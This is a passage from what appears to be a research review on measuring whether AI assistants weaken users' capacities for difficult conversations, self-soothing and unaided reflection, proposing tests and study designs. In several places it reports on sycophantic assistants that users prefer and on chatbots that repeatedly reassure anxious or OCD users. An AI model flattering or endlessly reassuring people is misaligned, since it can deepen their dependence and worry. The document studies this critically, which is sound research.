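To extend the quarrel experiments, researchers could ask participants to name a current disagreement they want to settle, take away the assistant, and ask two weeks later what they had done. Ruth would report whether she had contacted her sister, tried again after a cold answer, and talked with her about the actual dispute. Her sister, if she agreed to take part, would answer the same questions separately.

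Coders could judge from a recorded conversation whether Ruth asked for her sister's side, admitted her own part in the quarrel and stayed calm when her sister did not. Ruth controls these behaviours, so scoring them would be fairer than scoring whether the quarrel ended, which may only mean that one person gave in.

Researchers would have to account for Ruth's belief about who was right. If months of sympathetic replies have convinced her that every quarrel is her sister's fault, she may not attempt a repair even though she could do it well. Researchers could ask her to sort out a dispute in which she already accepts most of the blame. If she handled it as skilfully as ever, her judgment of who is at fault would be the more likely problem. They should also exclude anyone whose quarrel is with a violent partner, because renewed contact could endanger the participant.

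### Asking the other person

The people who deal with Ruth may notice a change before she does. After a conversation, her sister could report whether Ruth let her finish, seemed in a hurry to end it, and came back to the subject after they disagreed. These specific questions should work better than asking how patient Ruth is, because her sister's answer to that may reflect an opinion she formed in childhood.

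Researchers should choose the rater, because Ruth would probably pick a friend who never argues with her. They should also limit the ratings to in-person conversations, so that her sister doesn't rate the assistant's drafts.

Ruth's sister will answer differently depending on her mood, and with only one rater, we can't tell how much. It would help to have each participant also talk to four strangers, who then rate them. Each stranger would meet as many assistant users as non-users without knowing which are which. A stranger who marks everyone two points too low would then lower both groups' averages equally, so the comparison would stay fair. A good study would still include the sister's ratings, because strangers can't tell whether Ruth has changed since January.

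### Rehearsal as a way to build tolerance

Rehearsing with an assistant might also make people better at difficult conversations, since they can make their worst mistakes without consequences. The best evidence so far is the coaching trial described earlier, whose average improvement of 0.98 standard deviations is several times larger than any of the effects on expectation or satisfaction found by Ibrahim and colleagues. But the coaching trial aimed to teach a skill and then measured it, while the participants with sycophantic assistants were only asking for advice. Skill at acknowledging feelings is also different from tolerance, because a person can learn to say the right thing and still want to end the conversation early.

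For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 members of a Chinese-language online community who were in long romantic relationships with an AI. Some described benefits in their real lives, some described harm, and others noticed little effect. The researchers suggest that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. All of the interviewees were still in these relationships, so the sample leaves out people who had ended theirs out of regret or because they no longer needed them. The researchers did not test the interviewees' social skills.

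If Pang and colleagues are right, a trial might find no average effect because shy people had gained confidence while people already withdrawing from their friends had withdrawn further. Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence against such a split, at least over three weeks. The effects on their main outcomes did not depend on the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their earlier trust in AI advice. However, none of those outcomes measured tolerance, so the idea remains open.

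Researchers could give one group an assistant that writes their difficult messages, a second group an assistant that makes them rehearse, and a third group no assistant. All three would then face the same disagreement with a stranger, without help. If lost practice is the problem, the first group should do worse than the third, and the second should do at least as well as the third.

The rehearsal would have to be hard enough, because an assistant that plays Ruth's sister but gives way after one good sentence would teach Ruth to expect the same from her sister. Pang and colleagues recommend building some friction into AI companions, but users may not choose it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say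 it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to.

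## Measuring the ability to calm oneself

Testing whether Ruth can calm herself is harder to arrange than testing her patience. Researchers need her to be upset with nobody to turn to, whereas a patience test requires another person in the room. So far, studies of chatbots and emotion have mostly measured how distressed people feel, and people can feel better without getting better at calming themselves.

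### Four steps in calming down

Suppose Ruth's manager criticises her work in front of her team. On the way home she notices that her jaw is tight and that she keeps rehearsing what she should have said. She decides to go for a walk instead of rereading the manager's email. The first ten minutes don't help, but she keeps going, and by the time she gets home she feels almost normal. She has noticed her distress, chosen a response, stayed with it and recovered.

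*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) summarises how the psychologist James Gross sorts the many possible responses into five kinds. Ruth could avoid the next meeting, ask the manager to raise criticism in private, turn her attention to something else, remind herself that the manager was under pressure, or slow her breathing.

An assistant could take over each step or help her learn it:

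| Step | The assistant does it for her | The assistant helps her learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Names the feeling from what she types | Asks what she feels before offering a word for it |
| Choosing | Tells her to go for a walk | Asks what helped last time |
| Staying with it | Answers every message at once, so she never has to wait | Suggests that she walk for 20 minutes and write afterwards |
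| Recovering | Keeps the conversation going until she feels better | Asks the next day how long the feeling lasted |

Of the four, noticing is probably the least likely to be lost, because Ruth has to realise she is upset before she opens the assistant. Staying with a response is probably the most likely, because a comforting reply arrives in seconds while a walk takes half an hour.

The conversations that developers use as examples seem to rarely help people learn to calm themselves. Wang and colleagues classified 300 messages by human supporters in a standard dataset of emotional-support conversations. Practical suggestions made up 22% of the messages. Only 4% helped the other person see the situation differently, and about 7% built up their confidence that they could cope. Language models did the classifying and often disagreed about the finer categories, so these shares are rough.

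### Why reassurance can keep worry going

Ruth's sister hasn't answered her message for a day. Ruth asks the assistant whether her sister is angry. The assistant says her sister is probably busy, and Ruth relaxes. An hour later, Ruth wonders whether she described the message fairly, and asks again.

Psychologists call this reassurance-seeking, and they have studied it mainly in people with anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and related conditions. As with the avoidance described earlier, relief makes the person more likely to ask again, and they never discover that what they fear would not have happened even if they hadn't asked. According to *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, many people then doubt the answer and look for another. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* adds that asking shifts some of the responsibility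 to whoever answers.

Asking for reassurance means seeking certainty ("Is she angry with me?"), while asking for support means seeking company ("I've had an awful day, can we talk?"). *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* found that patients with OCD and patients with health anxiety both described reassurance as hard to resist, but fewer of those with health anxiety also sought support.

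The evidence that reassurance prolongs worry is suggestive but not strong. Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, recorded two consecutive check-ups with each of 95 people whose cancer was in remission. Doctors gave some form of reassurance in 97% of the check-ups. Patients' anxiety fell after the first check-up but had returned to its starting level by the second. That fits the theory, but ordinary nerves could also explain it more simply, since the first and last measurements both came just before an appointment, when most people are nervous. The immediate fall was also unrelated to how much reassurance patients received, so it may have been relief that the appointment was over.

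The most anxious patients were less anxious by the next check-up if their doctors had volunteered few remarks such as "you look well", and more anxious if their doctors had volunteered many. Doctors did not volunteer more reassurance to patients with higher anxiety scores, which makes it less likely that the patients' anxiety prompted the reassurance, but they may have been responding to something the questionnaires missed. Only an experiment that assigned the amount of reassurance at random could show whether it caused the change in anxiety.

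Some people now seek reassurance from assistants more often than a friend would tolerate. The compulsive reassurance-seekers in *Who's in Charge?* kept asking variations of the same question over 10 to more than 200 exchanges, although the answers stayed the same and the assistant often pointed out the pattern. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for OCD and argues that current chatbots harm people with the disorder by reassuring them. The posts are accounts from people who chose to share them, and they don't show how common the problem is or whether anyone's symptoms got worse.

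Developers can at least test how a chatbot responds to repeated requests for reassurance. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a simulated user with OCD keeps asking for a promise that nothing bad will happen. The test checks whether the chatbot keeps making that promise or encourages the user to tolerate some uncertainty.

Much of what Ruth brings to the assistant isn't reassurance-seeking. Wang and colleagues recommend comfort for acute distress and for stress a person can't control, but warn against repeated reassurance when someone is brooding. If Ruth's father died, an hour of sympathy from any source would do her no harm. The clinical research gives more reason to worry when she asks a fifth question about her sister in one evening.

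### Four capacities and one ratio

Wang and colleagues propose judging emotional-support systems by changes in four capacities of their users. Regulation means having several ways to handle a feeling, picking one that suits the situation and switching when it fails. Coping means acting on the cause of the distress. Autonomy means making decisions one endorses, and social connection means feeling close to others and feeling that one belongs.

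The model can represent the comfort trap because it keeps these capacities separate from each other and from how a person feels at the moment. If the assistant taught Ruth to calm down after every clash with her manager, her regulation would improve, but she might never ask for the meeting that would end the clashes. The model is a framework for research and doesn't specify how conversations change capacities, which only data from users could show.

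To track dependence, Wang and colleagues propose a ratio:

dependence ratio = upsets taken to the assistant ÷ (upsets taken to the assistant + upsets handled alone + upsets taken to other people)

Suppose Ruth has 20 upsets in June. She takes 12 to the assistant, handles 5 alone and talks to a friend about 3. Her ratio is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. Wang and colleagues average the ratio over time, so if researchers calculate it weekly, a week with one upset counts as much as a week with ten.

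Despite its name, the ratio measures reliance in the sense used here, because it doesn't show whether Ruth would find it hard to stop. It doesn't measure ability either, as these invented figures show:

| | To the assistant | Alone | To people | Ratio | Usual recovery time when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth in June | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 40 minutes |
| Ruth in December | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 90 minutes |
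| Ruth in January, after the service closes | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 90 minutes |
| Ruth's colleague | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0.6 | Unknown |

Between June and December, Ruth becomes much slower to recover alone, but her ratio stays the same. When the service closes, the ratio drops to zero overnight, but she is no better at calming down. Her colleague has the same ratio as Ruth but never handles an upset alone. If the capacity weakens from lack of practice, the share of upsets a person handles alone (a quarter for Ruth, none for her colleague) should predict the loss better than the share that goes to the assistant.

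Wang and colleagues call the ratio a measure of exposure and say researchers should interpret it alongside changes in capacity and access to human support. A high ratio may only mean someone has nobody to call. They also don't treat reliance as a loss of autonomy. A decision counts as autonomous if the user freely sought or accepted the guidance, her own goals shaped it, and she weighed it before acting. Ruth could meet all three conditions while consulting the assistant about everything.

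### Children calmed with screens

The closest evidence on how self-soothing changes over a longer period comes from young children. *Cure for tantrums?* (Konok, Binet and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 265 parents in Nova Scotia in 2020, when their children were three and a half on average, and again a year later. Parents reported how often they let their child use media to calm down. In the first survey, 38% did so regularly or frequently, and the rest rarely or never. Parents also rated the child's anger, impulsivity and effortful control, which is the ability to hold back a first impulse and stay focused.

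The table shows how strongly each measure in the first survey predicted the other a year later. The figures are standardised. Zero means no link, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| | Calming with devices → child's later behaviour | Child's behaviour → later calming with devices |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.128* | 0.159 |
| Effortful control | −0.108* | −0.001 |
| Impulsivity | −0.033 | 0.014 |

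Children whose parents regularly calmed them with devices scored 0.30 points higher for anger a year later, on a seven-point scale, than children who started out equally angry but were not regularly calmed this way. They also scored 0.18 points lower for effortful control. These modest differences remained after adjustment for total screen time, parenting stress and family background.

According to the abstract, angrier children were also more likely to get devices later, but that result was not significant (*p* = 0.094). The estimate is at least as large as the one for the opposite direction, though less certain, so the study doesn't rule out that difficult tempers lead to device use. Adjusting for a child's anger at the start also doesn't account for a temper that was already getting worse. The same parents rated their children and reported device use, which was measured with a single question.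 The first survey took place during a Covid lockdown.

Findings from other studies conflict with this one and with each other. In Israel, *Screen media exposure and behavioral adjustment in early childhood* (Gueron-Sela, Shalev and colleagues, 2022) found that children whose parents calmed them with media had more behaviour problems during lockdowns, but calming with media did not predict them after the lockdowns ended. Behaviour problems are a broader outcome than anger or effortful control, so the study could have missed a narrow effect on self-regulation.

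A US team led by the paediatrician Jenny Radesky surveyed 422 parents of children aged three to five. HealthDay (2022) reports that among boys, being calmed with devices three months into the study was associated with stronger emotional reactions at six months. *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* (Selak, Horvat and Žmavc, 2025) reports that Radesky's team found links in both directions in boys and in very active, outgoing children. Konok and colleagues cite another study that found an effect only in children who initially showed little negative emotion. Some of these results may be due to chance, since each study finds the effect in a different group of children.

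Even a solid finding about toddlers would have little bearing on Ruth. Toddlers are still learning to calm themselves, so a screen that interrupts this could cause never-skilling. Ruth learned decades ago and could only lose the skill. The tools also differ. In Michigan Medicine's *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*, Radesky says that a mobile device "doesn't teach a skill" but only distracts the child. Unlike a cartoon, an assistant can ask Ruth what made her angry. The findings are more relevant to a twelve-year-old who takes every upset to a chatbot, although children that age can already do much of their calming down by themselves.

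### A chatbot that helped after a breakup

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot that comforts users and also guides them through what psychologists call reappraisal. In one conversation of about 20 minutes, it asks what happened, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", questions the evidence for it and helps the user consider other explanations. A second call to the language model checks the user's progress, because a model that has to sympathise and challenge at the same time tends to do only the first.

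The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to surveys alone. After seven days, distress had fallen from a starting level of about 35 points by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, a fairly large difference (*d* = −0.70). In an exploratory follow-up about 36 days after the conversation, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points (*d* = −0.26). The gap had narrowed because the control group kept improving, and Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

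Talking to a friend or writing in a diary for 20 minutes might have helped as much, but the trial did not test this because the control group did neither. People in the chatbot group also saw their own distress scores, which may have influenced their later answers, and a third of all participants did not complete the seven-day survey. Still, the trial is reasonable evidence that an assistant can relieve distress for longer than an evening, and that comfort from an AI does not always wear off quickly or leave people worse off.

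The trial doesn't show that anyone became better at calming down. One participant realised that she had been blaming herself for a relationship in which she had done her best. That realisation may permanently change how she feels about her former partner without helping her calm down if she loses her job. Another wrote that the chatbot "gave me insights that I just couldn't see myself", which could mean that it taught the participant how to reach such insights or only that it supplied them.

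To find out which it was, researchers could ask both groups months later to write, without help, about something new that had upset them. The trial's checklist would be a good way to score the answers. During the conversation, the second call used it to check whether the user had identified a painful belief, challenged it and seriously considered another interpretation. If people from the chatbot group did these things alone more often than the controls, they would have learned a skill.

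### Instruments and what they capture

Psychologists have several ways to measure how people deal with distress, and each captures a different part of the sequence.

| Instrument | What it records | Step it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror tracing | How long a person continues with a frustrating task | Staying with it |
| Emotion-regulation questionnaire | How a person says they usually handle feelings | Noticing and choosing |
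| Phone prompts after an upset | How long distress takes to subside | Recovering |

Mirror tracing is a distress-tolerance task. Participants trace the outline of a star while seeing only a reflection of their hand, or while using a computer mouse that moves the cursor the wrong way. In one common version, a buzzer sounds at every mistake. Participants can stop at any time, and the score is how long they continue. Someone who stays furious for the full five minutes gets the top score, so the task measures willingness to put up with frustration rather than skill at reducing it. People also get better at tracing with practice, which makes the second test less frustrating than the first. Breath-holding tasks are similar but use physical discomfort instead of frustration.

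Questionnaires are easier to repeat. The Emotion Regulation Questionnaire measures how often people change the way they think about a situation and how often they hide their feelings. The Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale covers problems such as not knowing what one feels or losing control when upset. Neither was written with assistants in mind, so Ruth could truthfully answer that she often changes how she thinks about a bad situation, although since spring she has done so only with the assistant's help. Researchers would need to ask about upsets she handled alone, and even then they would learn only what she believes about herself.

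Phone prompts come closest to measuring how people calm themselves in daily life. *Worry and Positive Episodes in the Daily Lives of Individuals* (Vîslă, Zinbarg and colleagues, 2021) collected 514 reports from 49 people with generalised anxiety disorder to see how their anxiety changed from one episode to the next. In *The role of anxiety and gender in anticipation and avoidance*, adolescents answered questions on a smartphone three times a day for a week about what had made them anxious and whether they had avoided it. Three prompts a day are too few to time a recovery that takes less than an hour. Ruth would instead have to press a button when she got upset, and the phone would then ask her to rate her distress every ten minutes until it returned to its usual level.

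Researchers would compare how long the user takes to recover from upsets with and without the assistant. As in the Polish colonoscopy study, the day should determine whether the assistant is available, rather than the user's choice. A coin toss each morning could decide. Suppose her usual recovery time with the assistant falls from 25 minutes in June to 15 in December, while her time without it rises from 40 to 90, as in the table of invented figures. Researchers who recorded only the days with the assistant would conclude that she was recovering faster. Medians would be better than averages because some upsets won't have passed by bedtime and so have no exact length.

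Recovery also takes longer when worse things happen. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing each person's recovery with how people in a similar state usually recover from similar trouble. If Ruth's friends would also need 90 minutes to recover from what happened to her in December, her ability to calm herself has not declined. The prompts may also help people calm themselves, since answering questions about one's mood all evening is practice at noticing it. People without an assistant should therefore get the same prompts.

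It is uncertain whether anyone has yet used these instruments to follow assistant users over time. Kirk and colleagues report no results from these instruments in their month-long trial, and neither do MIT and OpenAI in theirs. Wang and colleagues found no measures of users' capacities in their audit, but they covered only preprints and would have missed a study in a clinical journal.

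## Telling lost ability from lost willingness and from faulty measurement

Suppose Ruth takes part in a study that tests her without the assistant. In January she spends 40 minutes thinking through an unfamiliar family dilemma on paper. In December she gives up on a similar one after 15 minutes. A year with the assistant may have made her worse at reflection, but other explanations fit too:

| Explanation | What happened in December | What would point to it |
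|---|---|---|
| Less able | She ran out of ideas | A large bonus for a good answer doesn't restore the quality of her reasoning |
| Less willing | The effort no longer seemed worth it | The bonus restores it |
| Better informed about alternatives | She knew an assistant could list the main points in seconds | She works as long as ever on problems where she knows it can't help |
| Tired of the test | She recognised the exercise and was bored | She also gives up early on test tasks she never hands to the assistant |
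| Judging by a new standard | She thought three good points were enough | She says she has finished, and now rates short sample answers more highly |

Several of these could be true at once, but only a lasting fall in ability would be a capacity loss.

### The price of effort

Effort discounting measures willingness by how much extra money a person wants for doing a harder task. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, introduced it with a memory task in which participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter shown a certain number of steps earlier. Comparing a letter with the one four steps back is harder than comparing it with the previous one.

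After practising each level, participants chose between repeating a hard level for $2 and the easiest level for $1. The offer for the easiest level then rose by 50 cents if they chose the hard level, or fell by 50 cents if they chose the easiest. Each later adjustment was half the previous one. After six choices, the offer was close to the point of indifference, where both options seemed equally good. Participants then had to carry out one of their choices, picked at random.

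On average, 25 younger adults were as willing to do the four-step level for $2 as the easiest level for $0.98, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the extra effort. The average for 25 older adults was $1.60. People would still give up more money to avoid harder levels after adjustment for accuracy and speed, so they weren't just avoiding tasks they did badly.

Suppose that in January a user is indifferent between $6 for an effortless task and $10 for a hard one, so she wants an extra $4 for the effort. By December she is indifferent between $4 and $10, so she wants an extra $6. Both times, researchers also give her 50 hard problems and promise a large bonus for accuracy. She solves 46 in January and 46 in December, so her willingness has fallen but her ability has not. If she had still wanted an extra $4 in December but had solved only 38 problems despite the bonus, her ability would have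 fallen instead.

The two tests need different payment rules. Westbrook and colleagues paid people for keeping up their effort, whatever their score, so that fear of failing would not affect their choices. An ability test should pay people for accuracy so that they try as hard as they can.

If the price rises and accuracy falls, the result is harder to interpret, because a less able person has to work harder at the same task and may reasonably want more money for it. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* (Crawford, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which older adults' price for understanding speech in background noise was related to their hearing and working memory. Researchers could make the December task easier until the user does as well as she did in January, then measure the price again. If the price returned to $4, lost ability would explain the rise.

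The price also depends on what people think the effort will achieve. Scheffel, Zerna and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating individual subjective values of emotion regulation strategies*, asked 120 people to look at unpleasant pictures while distracting themselves, taking the view of a detached observer or hiding their feelings, and then used a similar series of offers to measure how much they valued each strategy. These values predicted which strategy people later chose to repeat, and were more strongly related to how useful people found a strategy than to how much effort it took. If Ruth starts to want more money for calming herself by taking a detached view, she may have decided that it doesn't work.

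*Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* found a minority of people who clearly preferred harder levels of the memory task to the easiest one, so their price for effort would be negative. Researchers can identify such people by first asking which option they would choose for equal pay, as Scheffel and colleagues did.

Someone may also be tested on a day when their motivation is unusually low. In *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making*, Hewitt, Norbury and colleagues (2025) had 129 adults play a phone game up to eight times over about two weeks. Players could earn more coins by pressing a button faster. Their choices were fairly consistent from one game to another (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they chose more effort on days when they felt more motivated than usual. Motivation was also higher from Thursday to Sunday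 than from Monday to Wednesday. If researchers tested Ruth on a Saturday in January and a Monday in December, the weekday alone could make her seem less willing. They should test her several times in each period, on the same days of the week.

### A proposed version for difficult conversations

Of the tasks used in effort-discounting studies, listening to speech through noise is probably the closest to conversation. In a pilot study with 31 young adults, Crawford and colleagues found that people who wanted more money to do this kind of listening also tended to want more for the memory task. The correlation was 0.52, or 0.40 after adjusting for performance.

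The following version for conversation is a proposal with invented numbers. Ruth first talks for ten minutes with each of two trained actors, one pleasant and one difficult in the ways described earlier. She then chooses between talking to the difficult actor again for £10 and talking to the pleasant one for less. The researchers adjust the smaller sum until she has no preference. She also makes the same kind of choice between an easy and a hard version of the memory task.

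Suppose that in January she wants £4 extra for the difficult conversation and £3 extra for the hard memory task. If she wants £7 and £6 in December, she has become less willing to make either kind of effort, and the change has little to do with people. If she wants £7 and £3, she has become less willing only in conversation. The researchers would measure her ability separately by offering a bonus for a fair summary of the difficult actor's views. If her summaries were as good as before, she could still listen well but would want more money to do it.

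The price might reflect embarrassment or dislike as well as effort. Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, build on research that found people often avoid empathy when it seems demanding. In that research, people choose between empathising with someone and doing something more detached, such as describing them. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* found no significant link between people's choices in such a task and how much more effortful they found empathy, but the study was small and could have missed a modest link. Researchers should still ask Ruth how tiring and how unpleasant she found each conversation.

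### Practice that hides a decline

People often do better on a test the second time. In *Failure to account for practice effects leads to clinical misinterpretation*, 13 people who had not had the operation under study repeated a word-learning test, and their average score rose from 46 to 61. A gain of that size could hide a real decline.

Gains from practice can last for years. *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing* (Elman, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,608 men who took 30 measures of mental ability up to four times, about six years apart. The researchers estimated the effect of practice by comparing these men with newly added men of the same age who had never taken the tests. At each follow-up, between 7 and 12 of the measures showed a significant practice effect, of 0.14 to 0.35 standard deviations. Correcting for practice raised the share of men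 classified as having mild cognitive impairment in the last round from 16.3% to 21%.

A study of assistants could also include people who take the test for the first time at the end. In this invented example, the highest possible score is 30:

| | Tested in January and December | Tested only in December |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant users | 20, then 21 | 18 |
| People without an assistant | 20, then 23 | 20 |

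Among people tested only in December, assistant users scored two points lower than the others (18 against 20). Having taken the test before added three points in each group (21 − 18 and 23 − 20), so the assistant users who took it twice appear to have improved by a point despite the loss. If the two groups tested only in December had scored the same, the assistant users would have gained less from practice but lost no skill.

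This comparison works only if the newcomers resemble the people tested twice. Elman and colleagues found that the men they added in the second round had done worse on an aptitude test at about age 20, so the researchers had to adjust for this. Researchers could avoid the problem by randomly choosing at the start who will skip the January test.

Parallel forms, such as the equally difficult dilemmas above, stop people from relying on remembered answers but not from getting used to the type of task. To reduce this familiarity effect, *Study protocol for "In-vehicle sensors to detect changes in cognition"* proposes testing everyone twice at the start and using the second result as the baseline, since the biggest gain usually comes between the first and second tests. Ruth would have to take both tests before she got the assistant.

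### Standards that change

A rating can change because a person's idea of a high or low score has changed, which researchers call response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who rates their chronic back pain 5 out of 10, then rates the same pain 3 after experiencing the much worse pain of renal colic. Similarly, Ruth might rate her own patience lower after a year with an assistant that never gets irritated, even if her patience hasn't changed.

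One remedy is to ask people in December to rate both how they are now and how they were in January. Suppose Ruth rated her patience 7 out of 10 in January and rates it 5 in December. Looking back, she now thinks she deserved only 5 in January as well. Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, calculate the shift as follows, here with Ruth's ratings:

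- Unadjusted change = December rating − original January rating = 5 − 7 = −2
- Adjusted change = December rating − recalled January rating = 5 − 5 = 0
- Shift = adjusted change − unadjusted change = 0 − (−2) = 2

If Ruth remembers January accurately, she is as patient as before but has a stricter standard. Such shifts can be large. Marmura and colleagues followed 171 people who had knee surgery and found average shifts of 3 to 18 points on 100-point scales one and two years later. Patients generally remembered their knees as worse than they had reported before the operation.

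But memory has biases of its own. Vanier and colleagues explain that people who wrongly expect a skill to have improved tend to remember their earlier skill as worse than it was. A user who has read that AI weakens the mind might make the opposite mistake and remember herself as sharper than she was. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* raises the same concern in its title.

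Researchers can also use anchoring examples, descriptions of invented people for participants to rate. They could ask Ruth in January and again in December to rate the patience of Maya, who listens to her brother complain for half an hour and then says she has to go. If Ruth gives the same description a 7 in January and a 5 in December, her standard for patience has changed.

*Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* explains that this method assumes everyone understands the examples in the same way and judges themselves by the standard they apply to the invented characters. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes one of the first attempts to use the method over time to study response shift, after which the researchers doubted the method's reliability. A detailed description makes the character clearer but can also make her harder to identify with,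 so people may judge her differently from themselves.

### Questions that change their meaning

A question can mean one thing in January and another in December. Ruth might agree that she can "work out what to say in a difficult conversation", and by December be counting the assistant's help. A standard model describes her answer to a question as:

answer = τ + λη + ε

Here η is her capacity, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ is the question's starting level, and ε is random error. Suppose λ is 0.8 and ε is 0. In January, τ is 1 and her capacity is 5, so she answers 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. By December, counting the assistant has raised τ to 2, so her answer rises to 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 even though her capacity has fallen to 4.

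Researchers look for such changes with tests of measurement invariance, which compare several questions about the same thing. Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque (2026) explain in *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* that researchers first check whether the questions still group together in the same way, then whether each λ has stayed the same, and then whether each τ has. If most of the τ values have changed, a difference between the January and December averages may come from the questions rather than the people.

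Van de Velde and colleagues found that Dutch measures of stress, emotional exhaustion and mood worked in the same way over six months among 237 Flemish teachers. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* found that the questions in a depression questionnaire worked in the same way from the second month to the twelfth, but not when the baseline assessment was included. A similar failure in Ruth's questionnaire would rule out a simple comparison of her answers from before and after she got the assistant.

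Ratings by other people can have the same problem. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* found a change over the first few assessments in how clinicians' ratings of adolescents grouped together. Ruth's sister might likewise start to judge her by different criteria.

Invariance tests can also miss a change that affects every answer. If Ruth counted the assistant's help in all her answers, they might rise together, and the result could look like a real improvement. Adding "without any help from an AI" to every question would be safer.

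### Tests that are too easy

A test can't register a decline in someone who still gets the top score. In *Validity and reliability of the pediatric quality of life inventory™ 4.0*, a study of children treated for burns, between 28% and 55% of social functioning scores were at the maximum, depending on the version of the questionnaire.

Suppose researchers could rank 20 disagreements by difficulty, and Ruth could handle the easiest 14 in January but only the easiest 11 in December. She would get full marks both times on a test that used only the easiest 10. The best remedy is to include some disagreements that almost nobody handles well.

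If the data already have a ceiling, researchers can use a Tobit model, which treats a top score as "at least this good". In the simulations in *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, ordinary analyses gave biased results, but a Tobit model for repeated measurements gave unbiased ones when each person was measured three times.

### When people say the AI taught them

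People can also believe they are learning from an AI while their unaided results get worse. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. They recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed attention checks.

In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged four new headlines alone. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot's help. But accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

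Rani and colleagues also asked participants whether they felt the AI had taught them to tell true from false, and sorted them into five groups by how their written answers changed from week 0 to week 4. The largest group, 18 people or 27%, began sceptical and became more confident in the AI. One first complained that the AI didn't cite its sources, but by week 4 said it had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. The researchers conclude that people in this group reported better skills while their performance declined.

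A study that relied on these answers would have missed the fall in accuracy, so self-report is not enough. But the decline is an average for all 67 participants, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for the 18. Even if it did, the change for this group would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points, because each person judged only four new headlines per session.

The grouping is also loose, since the paper uses the same remarks by one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence. Because the question was about what the AI had taught participants, a positive answer may express trust in the AI as much as confidence in their own skill.

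The fall in accuracy may not be a loss of ability either. Accuracy measured at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependency or tiredness explains at least part of the larger fall in accuracy measured after chatbot use. By a rough calculation, even the 8.5-point difference between the two declines could be due to chance. No group did the same task without AI, so the study can't rule out that people lost interest or that the later headlines were harder.

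Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Comparing these ratings with accuracy on the same unaided headlines would show more directly who overestimated their skill.

### Measures for each capacity

For each of Ruth's three capacities, researchers could use the following measures, most of which nobody has yet tried on assistant users:

| Capacity | Ability | Willingness | Preference |
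|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for effortful human interaction | How long she stays with a difficult stranger and how fairly she sums up their view, with a bonus for both | Extra pay she wants for a difficult conversation instead of a pleasant one | Whether she picks a person or the assistant for advice of similar quality, with no difference in cost or waiting time |
| Self-soothing | Recovery time after comparable upsets on days when a coin toss rules out the assistant | Extra pay she wants for using a demanding way of calming down instead of an easy one | Whether she turns to the assistant, a friend or neither when both are available |
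| Unaided reflection | Quality of her written reasoning about a new dilemma, with a bonus for quality | Extra pay she wants for 20 minutes of hard thinking instead of an easy task | Whether she chooses to think alone, ask a friend or ask the assistant when all three are free |

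## Designing studies that follow users for months or years

Even with good measures of ability, willingness and preference, researchers have to decide whom to test, when, and whom to compare them with. The randomised trials of chatbots described earlier followed people for about a month at most. Surveys have followed users for a year, but they can't easily separate the effects of heavy use from its causes.

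### Five designs

| Design | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to assistant styles | Does one kind of assistant cause more loss than another? | Everyone has an assistant, so a loss common to all styles stays hidden |
| Random encouragement to use or avoid an assistant | What does use do to people who change their habits when encouraged? | Many people ignore the encouragement |
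| Planned withdrawal and return | How do established users manage without the assistant, and do they recover? | Nobody knows how able they were before they started |
| Observational panel | How do use and ability change over years of ordinary life? | Something else may change both |
| Natural experiment, such as an outage | What happens when many people lose the assistant at once? | Usually short, with no earlier test of the users |

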